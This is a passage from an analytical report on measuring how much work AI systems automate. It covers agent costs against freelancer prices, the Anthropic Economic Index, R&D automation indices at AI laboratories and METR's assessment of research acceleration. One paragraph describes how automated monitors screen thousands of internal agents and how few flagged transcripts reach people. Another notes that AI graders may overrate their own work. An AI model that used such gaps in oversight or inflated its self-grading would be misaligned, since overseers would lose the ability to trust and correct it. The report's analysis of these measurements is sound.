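The charter's plain wording favours leaving price out of its test. But the comparison is still unequal if an agent can spend unlimited money on a job that a freelancer did for $200. A tester could limit the agent's spending on each project to the freelancer's price and then count the accepted deliverables. Publishing the automation rate for spending limits of a tenth of that price, the full price and ten times the price would let readers apply their own definition. The Center for AI Safety plans to study how results change with spending, which would supply most of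 the data needed.

### Hours worked and days waited

Parity in time can mean parity in labour time, the hours someone works on a job, or in elapsed time, the wait between ordering the work and receiving it. The Remote Labor Index records freelancers' labour time, which has a median of 11.5 hours, but limits agents' elapsed time to 24 hours. An agent that used the full 24 hours on the median project would take about twice as long as the freelancer worked. But a freelancer who worked on it four hours a day would deliver it on the third day, after the agent.

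Agents can work nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes up about 40 of them, so an agent working at half a person's pace would still finish a long project in about half the calendar time.

Agents and freelancers can both work in parallel. A company with enough computing power could run agents on all 240 projects at once and have every result within a day. The freelancers needed more than 6,000 hours in total, but 240 of them working at once would take only as long as the longest project, which took over 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. The agents' advantage in elapsed time is therefore far smaller than the ratio of 6,000 hours to 24.

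One reviewer would then need 46 hours to check the 240 deliverables at 11.4 minutes each, almost twice as long as the agents took to make them. Clients whose project failed, which was five out of six with Fable 5, would also have to start again with a freelancer, up to a day late. Clients could avoid the delay by starting the freelancer and the agent together, but then the agent wouldn't save them any money.

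Many agents can also share one project. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's engineers had Fable 5.2 design a prototype operating system, which took eight days with over 1,000 agents writing, testing and reviewing code. If 1,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have worked 192,000 hours, close to a century of one person's full-time work. The actual total could be far smaller, since agents may run for only minutes each. Eight days is impressively fast, but any saving can't be calculated without the bill.

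Users can pay for more speed. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task across a set of benchmarks. Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If generating tokens took up all 45 minutes, fast mode at its top speed would finish the same task in 18 minutes for about $53. Either mode could count as reaching parity with a freelancer who takes half an hour and charges $40, but standard mode only on cost and fast mode only on time.

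### How quickly a cost verdict goes out of date

In October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, Scale AI concluded that the fear of imminent, widespread automation was "not supported by the data". The score was a fair description of the agents of that month, but weak evidence about the next year's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, lists the index's ranking of 10 November 2026:

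| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 budget per project as Fable 5, an accepted project cost at most $364 including failed runs, down from about $950 four months earlier. That is below the mean freelance price but above the median. Even if every run used its whole budget, trying the agent first would save money if freelancers charged an average of $600 for the projects it completed, because it would avoid $248 in freelance fees per attempt (41.3% × $600). If the average were $287, as it was for the projects Manus completed, each attempt would avoid only $119 in fees, and runs that used their whole budget would lose money. The average should move towards $600 as agents complete more of the set, because at 100% it would be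 the average of all the projects.

Welingelichte Kringen also quotes the Center for AI Safety as writing that the score doubles every three months, and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. The article notes that this is a prediction and that a percentage cannot keep doubling. A score of 41.3% can double only once more. The evidence that agents are cheaper is also weaker than the evidence on quality, because the July results gave budgets rather than actual costs.

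Prices can fall even without better models. Economists and AI researchers disagree on how fast they fall, mainly because they measure different things. A token price is what a company charges for a unit of text, while a task price also depends on how many tokens the model uses. O'Shei notes that Fable 5.2 generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model in the same tests, which would outweigh a 20% discount per token.

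Epoch AI found that the token price of models that reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running the whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best results for their price. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. In the Remote Labor Index, the budget similarly rose from $30 to $150 as the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

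Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices fell much more slowly. His index covers models across the market, not only those offering the best value, and adjusts token prices for the models' abilities. It fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months.

An earlier version of Zhu's paper also estimated the change in price per completed task, but he withdrew that result in November 2026. His three estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of that price are +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and each margin of error includes zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same count for earlier months.

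His data therefore do not contradict *The Price of Progress*, or a later Epoch AI estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. His data include only 14 of the 87 models used in that estimate. But they do not show whether the typical task, rather than the task done by the best-value model, is still getting cheaper.

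The choice of trend makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose an accepted project costs $950 and the agent's quality stays the same. The time until it costs $200 would be:

| Assumed fall in price | Time to reach $200 |
|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 8 months |
| 5 times a year | 12 months |
| 40% a year | 3 years |
| No fall, as in Zhu's index for early 2026 | Never |

None of these trends comes from freelance projects. Gundlach and colleagues studied science questions, mathematics problems and software fixes, which rely much less on design programs than making a 3D model does. The first two rows also cover the best-value models, and a client who uses the most capable model may see its price rise.

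Freelancers' prices change as well. *Remote Labor Index* does not adjust them for inflation, and most of the projects with a known date are up to five years old, so the prices probably understate what the same work would cost now. Competition from AI may lower prices, however. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the index's median project. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, but the average income per contract fell 13%. If all freelance prices fell by 13%, trying Fable 5 first would save money only if its July runs cost under $82 on average, instead of $95.

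Average prices on a platform can rise even while each kind of work gets cheaper, because clients may stop posting the small jobs that AI can do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. If a tester updated the freelancer price using the platform's average, agents could therefore look cheaper only because the remaining jobs are bigger. Asking freelancers to quote again for the same 240 projects would avoid this.

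## Measuring AI's share of work from usage records

A usage-based index starts from the work that people already give to an AI system, whereas in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, testers choose the tasks. The most detailed usage-based index is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic has tracked how people use Claude since January 2025.

### One conversation's path through the index

Suppose a travel agent asks Claude what a ten-day group tour of Japan would cost, then what the same tour would cost with cheaper hotels. *Economic primitives*, Anthropic's January 2026 report, describes the steps that turn such a conversation into a statistic.

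1. Anthropic draws a random sample. For this report it took a million conversations from one week in November 2025 on Claude.ai, where people use Claude directly. It took another million records from its programming interface (API), through which companies build Claude into their own software.
2. Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, so that Anthropic's researchers can work with the answers and not the transcript.
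3. The system assigns the conversation to an O*NET task. Here that would probably be "Compute cost of travel and accommodations", one of a travel agent's tasks.
4. Claude labels how the user and the model divided the work.
5. Anthropic adds up the labels, and to protect privacy it leaves out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts.

The labels in step 4 fall into two groups, automation and augmentation. In automation, the user delegates the task, either with a single instruction ("directive" use) or with an instruction followed by corrections (a "feedback loop"). In augmentation, the user works with the model to develop something, asks it to explain a subject, or has it check their own work. The travel agent's request for cheaper hotels looks like a feedback loop, so her conversation would count as automation. If she had planned the route herself and discussed each stop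 with Claude, it would count as augmentation. Many real conversations lie between the two, and Claude has to assign each of them to one group.

In January 2026 Anthropic added five measures it calls economic primitives. The averages in the table come from Anthropic's profile of the November Claude.ai sample.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours |
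| | Time the person needs with Claude | 15 minutes |
| | Whether the conversation contains several tasks | 9% do |
| Skill | Whether the user could have done the task alone | 88% could |
| | Schooling needed to understand the request, and the reply | 12.2 years for each |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19% and 35% |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% did |

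Autonomy differs from automation. Someone who tells Claude to translate a paragraph into French delegates the whole task but leaves it few decisions.

To check the new measures, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users sent in as feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It aimed only for "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher value should indicate, say, a harder task, and it warns against treating the values as exact.

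### From conversations to occupations

The simplest way to get from conversations to jobs is task coverage, the share of an occupation's O*NET tasks that appear in the data at all. It treats a task that fills most of the day like one that comes up twice a year, and it ignores whether Claude did the task well. Anthropic's newer measure, effective AI coverage, corrects for both:

effective AI coverage = sum over all tasks of (task's share of working time × Claude's success rate on it)

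Tasks that don't appear in the data add nothing. The time shares combine Claude's estimates of how long each task takes with O*NET's survey of how often workers do it.

Data entry workers have nine tasks, and only two appear in the Claude.ai data, so their task coverage is 22%. But one of the two, reading and entering data from source documents, takes more of their time than any other task, and Claude has a high success rate on it. Anthropic shows effective coverage only in a chart, so the time shares and success rates below are invented. If the two tasks took 75% of the working day and Claude succeeded 80% of the time, effective coverage would be 60%. By contrast, Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes the most time. If the covered half took 30% of the day and Claude succeeded 67% of the time, effective coverage would be 20%.

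An error in the estimated success rate can change whether AI counts as doing "most" of a job. If Claude's true success rate on data entry were 60% instead of 80%, effective coverage would drop from 60% to 45%, which is no longer "most" of the job. Errors in data entry are also hard to see. A grader who read only the conversation might well have marked the invented bill figures in the experiment by Wang and colleagues as correct.

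A tester also has to decide how often a task must appear before it counts. To measure coverage, Anthropic counts every task above its privacy limit of 15 conversations in a million. It used a stricter limit of 200 to estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. With a limit of 15, the same method gives about 5 points. Anthropic chose 200 because that limit reproduced the result of an earlier study with a smaller sample, which makes the two results consistent but doesn't show that 200 is right. Multiplying the time savings by Claude's success rates cut the 1.8 points to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

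### The trend since January 2025

Each report describes usage from one or two months earlier. The table combines figures from the January report, Anthropic's summary of it, and the March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers a week in February.

| Usage in | Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | Top ten tasks, API | Automation, Claude.ai | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Jobs with AI use in at least a quarter of tasks |
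|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – | 41% | 55% | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 42% | 55% | – |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% | 49% | 47% | – |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% | 45% | 52% | 49% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% | – | slightly higher | about 49% |

The top-ten columns show the share of usage that went to the ten most common tasks. The most common task in November was modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations and a tenth of API records.

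In the three Claude.ai columns, automation leads augmentation only in August 2025, although the models improved throughout. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It had also switched the labelling model from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, though it found that such switches had a modest effect.

Concentration on Claude.ai dropped from 24% to 19% for reasons that have little to do with what Claude can do. Programmers moved their work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic goes through the API. Students in some countries were on holiday, so coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. New users asked about sport and home maintenance, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

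Anthropic labelled about three-quarters of API records as automation in November, but the share fell sharply by February. Augmentation rose only slightly, so more records must have fitted neither label. Claude Code is a likely cause, because it splits a programming job into many small requests, each recorded separately. The index can therefore change when software sends its requests differently, even if programmers delegate as much as before.

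The 36% and 49% figures for jobs are not comparable, so the rise between them is weaker evidence of spreading AI use than it appears. The 36% comes from the first sample alone, while the 49% combines all the samples so far. Once a task has appeared in any sample it stays counted, so the combined figure can hardly fall, and each new sample gives rare tasks another chance to appear. The share of jobs also depends on how many of a job's tasks must involve AI use for the job to count. In the early data, only about 4% of jobs had AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks.

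The main text of the June 2026 report doesn't update these series. Anthropic had begun to sample continuously and to record what each conversation produced, such as a document, an explanation or an app. It found that people leave more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. The gap was 0.37 points on the five-point autonomy scale, and two-thirds of it came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they make the same kind of thing. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Among conversations using Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the product affects autonomy even when the model is similar. In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed 26 June as its latest update.

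### Exposure ratings and workers' own estimates

Before usage records were available, economists estimated AI's reach by rating tasks. The best-known ratings are in *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They used a separate label for tasks where someone would first have to build extra software around the model. Tasks that meet the standard are "exposed", and an occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that are exposed.

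Raters judge the tasks without running a model on them, so they can cover the whole economy, including tasks that nobody has tried to give to an AI system, and users' habits don't affect the result. But the ratings are predictions about speed. If a contract that takes a lawyer four hours takes two with a model's help, the task is exposed, though the lawyer still does two hours of work. An occupation could have 100% exposure even if AI does none of its tasks alone, so even perfectly accurate ratings wouldn't show that a "highly autonomous" system outperforms anyone.

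For its June report, Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. It asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. On average, their answers were higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude, and lower than the share that a language model could do in theory, according to a commonly used exposure measure. This ordering makes sense because usage records miss tasks that people give to other systems or to none, and exposure counts tasks that AI could only speed up. Anthropic adds that not everybody does every task listed for their occupation, and that heavier AI users were overrepresented in its survey.

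The respondents are far from representative of all workers. About 30% have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employment, and only 12% are women. People with at least 15 years in their field put the share of work that AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The experienced workers may know about difficulties that newcomers haven't met, or newcomers may have easier tasks. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months.

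Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 5% of US workers and over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the average expected share as 28% for workers and 75% for staff, from polls of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees. The two groups do different jobs, so both could be right about their own. But a task-share estimate based on asking people can vary widely depending on who answers.

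### What usage shows about "outperform"

Usage records show what people do with AI, and turning that into a claim about ability takes several further assumptions.

Anthropic estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before Claude's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate was about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, although the second figure extends a straight line well beyond most of the data. METR, which evaluates AI models on a fixed set of software tasks, puts the figure at about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5, the model that most of the sampled users had. Anthropic explains that its figures are higher because users can break a long job into steps, correct Claude as they go, and choose tasks they expect to work.

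This kind of selection can make a better model look worse. Suppose a model can do 60 of 100 kinds of task, and cautious users bring it 50, of which it completes 45, a success rate of 90%. Its successor can do 80, and users who have grown bolder bring it 95, of which it completes 76. The success rate falls to 80%, although the successor can do a third more kinds of task.

The records also come from one company's customers. About 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February involved computer and mathematical tasks, and an equally capable model with fewer programmers among its users would have different shares. The users may not be the workers who normally do the tasks, either. Educational tasks made up 15% of Claude.ai conversations in November, mostly help with coursework and preparing teaching materials, so a student who wants an essay explained may be counted under a teacher's job. Radiologists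 rank high on effective coverage because Claude often succeeds at interpreting images and writing reports, but some of those conversations may come from patients who want to understand a scan.

Claude also judges its own success. In the November data, Sonnet 4.5 did most of the work and all of the grading. These grades may be too generous. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed more than twice as many projects as human judges did, even though it could open the files and compare them with a freelancer's. Claude has less evidence, since it sees a conversation but not what the user did with the result. Claude could also underrate its work. It rated only 49% of the API records as successful, but each record is a single request and reply, so a sound first step in a longer job could look like a failure.

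The time estimates have the same weakness. Claude's estimates average 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it, which implies that people work about 12 times as fast. Yet Sacher and colleagues found that, even for tasks that suit AI, only 26% of US adults who use it at work say a task takes a quarter of the time or less. Claude's users may gain more than the average worker, as Anthropic's own staff say they do. But a conversation log ends when the user leaves, so it doesn't include any checking that follows. In GDPval, that checking removed most of the speed-up.

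Even with perfect grading, the share of conversations about a task would not measure how much of that task is done with AI. Suppose programmers fix 1,000 bugs in a week and use Claude for 60 of them, while clerks write 40 letters and use Claude for all 40. Bug fixing makes up 60% of the conversations and letters 40%, but Claude takes part in 6% of the bug fixing and all of the letter writing. To compute Claude's share of each kind of work, a tester needs to know how much work people do without Claude, which Claude's records don't show. A single company can count that work more easily internally, as Anthropic has tried to do for its research.

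Usage records also leave out what happens after the conversation. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A company that stops recruiting clerks and one that gives its clerks more time with customers could send Claude the same requests.

The index does not compare Claude's work with a person's. It counts a request as a success if Claude completed it, even if a competent professional would have done it better, so a success rate of 100% on every task would not show that Claude outperforms anyone.

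### What people will entrust to AI

The best argument for usage records is that they show what people are willing to hand over to AI when the result matters to them. A company that uses Claude to process its invoices pays for every request and has to deal with the mistakes, while a GDPval grader loses nothing if a bad report wins. Usage records also include work that benchmarks leave out, such as tasks that involve private data, unwritten context or the company's own software. Some of the API evidence is strong in this respect. In November, 64% of API records were directive, and office and administrative tasks made up 13% of traffic, up 3 points since August.

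If customers keep paying for a service that Claude judges to fail half the time, either Claude's judgment is too strict or a 50% success rate is worth the price to them. Either would be useful to know, and a benchmark wouldn't show it. A model that costs a few cents per attempt can be worth using on work where it often fails, as long as failures are easy to spot.

How much users trust a model is an unreliable guide to its ability, because trust also depends on habit and on the product. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after Anthropic controlled for task, model, country and other factors. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that they were also 8.7 points less likely to give Claude an instruction and take the result. If delegation measured ability, these more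 successful users should have delegated more, not less. They may have learned that collaboration works better, or they may bring work that needs more of their own judgment.

People may also delegate tasks that AI can't do reliably. If they don't check the results, they may keep doing so for months without noticing that the results are often wrong. In the survey, people who delegated more also thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned from experience what Claude can do, or that they may delegate more because they already believed in it.

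Usage records are better evidence about Nilsson's standard than about the charter's. If many customers automate a task, keep paying for it and can tell when the AI makes mistakes, AI probably does at least part of that task "acceptably". A task's absence from the records is much weaker evidence that AI can't do it, since a hospital, for example, may forbid using a model for work it could do well.

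A tester could use the records to find the tasks that people most often delegate to AI, then run GDPval's blind comparisons on a sample of them. This would measure how often AI outperforms people on work they already give it. Privacy is the main obstacle, because testers would need users' permission to see their requests and files, and the users who agree may not be typical.

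## Measuring AI's share of work inside AI laboratories

An AI company's records cover the work its staff do without AI as well as the work they give to it, while customers' conversations show only the work given to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic used its own records to estimate how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Its R&D Automation Index gives the share of work done at a stated level of autonomy, so it is the task-share test closest to the charter's phrase "highly autonomous".

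### Epoch AI's automation levels

Anthropic took the levels from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists the tasks that make up AI research. O\*NET itself, the government's database, is too coarse for this purpose. Its closest occupation, computer and information research scientists, has 15 tasks, and one of them, analyzing problems to develop hardware or software solutions, describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

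Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running models, analysing results and communicating them. One group of tasks covers monitoring training runs, catching problems and recovering from them. The researchers split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They rated each task from 0 to 5.

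| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything, and AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example to look something up or polish a text |
| 2, Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
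| 4, Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to the training data improves a model's arithmetic. At level 2, she writes the code for the experiment and AI finds a bug in it. At level 3, AI writes most of the code, but she chooses the comparisons and decides what each result means. At level 4, she asks whether the change helps, receives an answer with charts, objects to one comparison and approves the corrected version. Level 4 is close to the autonomy level that Morris and colleagues call "Expert".

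Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that a list based on how people work today may miss what AI systems do differently, since AI systems may not need a memo that a human team would write.

### Anthropic's 26%

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude models then rated the work. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

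The result depends heavily on which level counts as AI doing the work.

| Level required | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3 or above | over 90% |
| 4 or above | 26% |
| 5 | 0% |

Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, according to Scientific American. This figure and the 26% can both be true, because a person who chooses the experiment, directs the coding closely and interprets the result is still in charge even if Claude writes every line.

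The zero partly reflects a strict definition. According to Mint, Anthropic's version of level 5 requires the AI to find the problem itself, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. Epoch AI requires only that AI do the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Work that a person requests in one sentence and never looks at again could therefore be level 5 under Epoch AI's wording and level 4 under Anthropic's.

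Level 4 work can also get little human supervision. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, far too many for its staff to follow step by step. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so whoever requested the work still has to notice a badly designed experiment. Work would also look like level 4 if someone approved the results without reading them.

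The share of work above a threshold can rise much faster than the average level of the work. Here the share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and between 64% and 74% of the work was at level 3 in August. If nearly all of February's work had been at level 3, the rise would mean that a quarter of the work moved up one level, and the average level would have gone from about 3.0 to 3.3.

The share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose Claude led one of every 100 tasks in February. If researchers kept doing the other 99 and gave Claude 34 extra tasks that nobody would have had time for, Claude would lead 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%. Laboratories do expand their work this way. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, although the company also had more computing power.

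As with any task share, the figure would also change if each piece of work counted by the hours it would take a person.

The ratings are another source of error. Because there is much more work at level 3 than at level 4, a rater that tends to rate work slightly too high distorts the share more than one that tends to rate it slightly too low. If Claude wrongly marked a tenth of the level 3 work as level 4, the true share would be about 19%. If it wrongly marked a tenth of the level 4 work as level 3, the true share would be about 29%. The February figure is some evidence against the first error. A rater making that error would have reported far more than 1% in February, if much of the work was already at level 3 and the same rater judged both months. But Slack messages may have changed since then, for instance if agents now write more of the progress reports that the rater reads.

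### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern by September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

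Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

The 3.1 figure measures effort spent, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to it as one that succeeds. Taken as a share of work, it would mean agents did 76% of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point, that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

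OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's task list. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Some teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. The drop in visitors is indirect evidence that the agents gave useful help, but it's harder to inflate than a usage figure, because researchers whose agents gave bad advice would presumably have kept coming.

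The most direct evidence is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The chart may not settle the disagreement. It leaves out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, but a success rate near 50% measured on 50 sessions still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A modest rise in one group of tasks could therefore look like no change, and no change could look like a modest rise.

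OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. If 50 of 100 sessions succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. These tasks would take a person at most a day, while the definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. The claim can still be true, because the definition includes the phrase "under human direction", so a system can qualify as an intern even if a person regularly has to correct its course. A one-line reminder and a complete change of plan count equally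 in this figure. It also averages over months in which the models improved, so it may overstate how much help the latest ones need.

Outside researchers have tested the part of research that OpenAI's definition leaves to people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own. Still, the outcome fits OpenAI's data, in which agents write a lot of code and do very little planning.

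### From share of work to speed of research

The share of a laboratory's work that AI automates differs from how much its research speeds up. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, the other work would also have to go nearly 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, reported no sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

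METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, draws on interviews with staff and about eleven weeks of access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR looked at how fast the models' scores had grown, rather than rating tasks. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

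Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. This is less than a doubling, so it is consistent with the system card, but the same calculation at the upper end of the confidence interval gives 2.4 times.

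METR also found that Claude mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these will soon matter more. A laboratory can therefore speed up a lot while its share of work at level 5 is still zero, so an index that counted only autonomous work would not have shown the speedup.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed. Even if the answers were accurate, a company whose staff did half of their work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed would move only 1.8 times as fast.

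METR's own estimate could be wrong in either direction. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate progress in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI automates more research tasks.

### Who can check the numbers

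Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may well be true, but the same reasoning would apply to the records behind the 26% figure.

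In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

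It is unclear whether Anthropic's interests would push the index up or down. A high figure advertises Claude to customers, and to investors shortly before the company sells shares to the public, while a low one makes its research look less dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company has already crossed it. The one error documented so far is on the low side. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

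OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a measure that doesn't require judging who did the work. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. OpenAI gives the logarithm of its models' perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. If companies used the same test text, outsiders could compare how quickly each company's models were improving. But perplexity doesn't show whether people or agents found the improvements, so it could only supplement an automation index.

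The most useful check on the 26% would be for outsiders to rate some of the same work. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor measures like this one. If they rated a random sample of 400 pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the share at level 4 to within about 4 percentage points. Comparing the two sets of ratings would also show whether Claude rates itself too highly.

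## From shares of tasks to whole jobs

Nilsson's employment test counted jobs, whereas GDPval counts tasks. A system that can do most tasks may still be unable to do most jobs, because the tasks in a job depend on one another. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes most of the code while people still lead most of the research, and a similar gap is possible in any occupation.

A financial analyst might collect data, clean it, build a model, write a report and prepare slides. Each task uses the result of the one before, so an error in any of them can make the slides wrong. Suppose an AI system does each task correctly 85% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.5's wins-or-ties rate on GDPval. If its failures are independent and nobody repairs them, it gets all five right in 0.85^5 = 44% of jobs, though a test that counted tasks would score it at 85%.

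### When a person repairs the failures

The 44% could be far off if the failures are not independent. The system would complete 85% of the jobs if it always failed on the same difficult ones, and only 25% if no two failures ever fell on the same job.

The chance of completing several tasks in a row also depends on what counts as a failure. Experts judged about 71% of GPT-5's losing deliverables good enough to use. If the same were true of GPT-5.5, about 96% of its work would be usable, and it would produce five usable results in a row 80% of the time.

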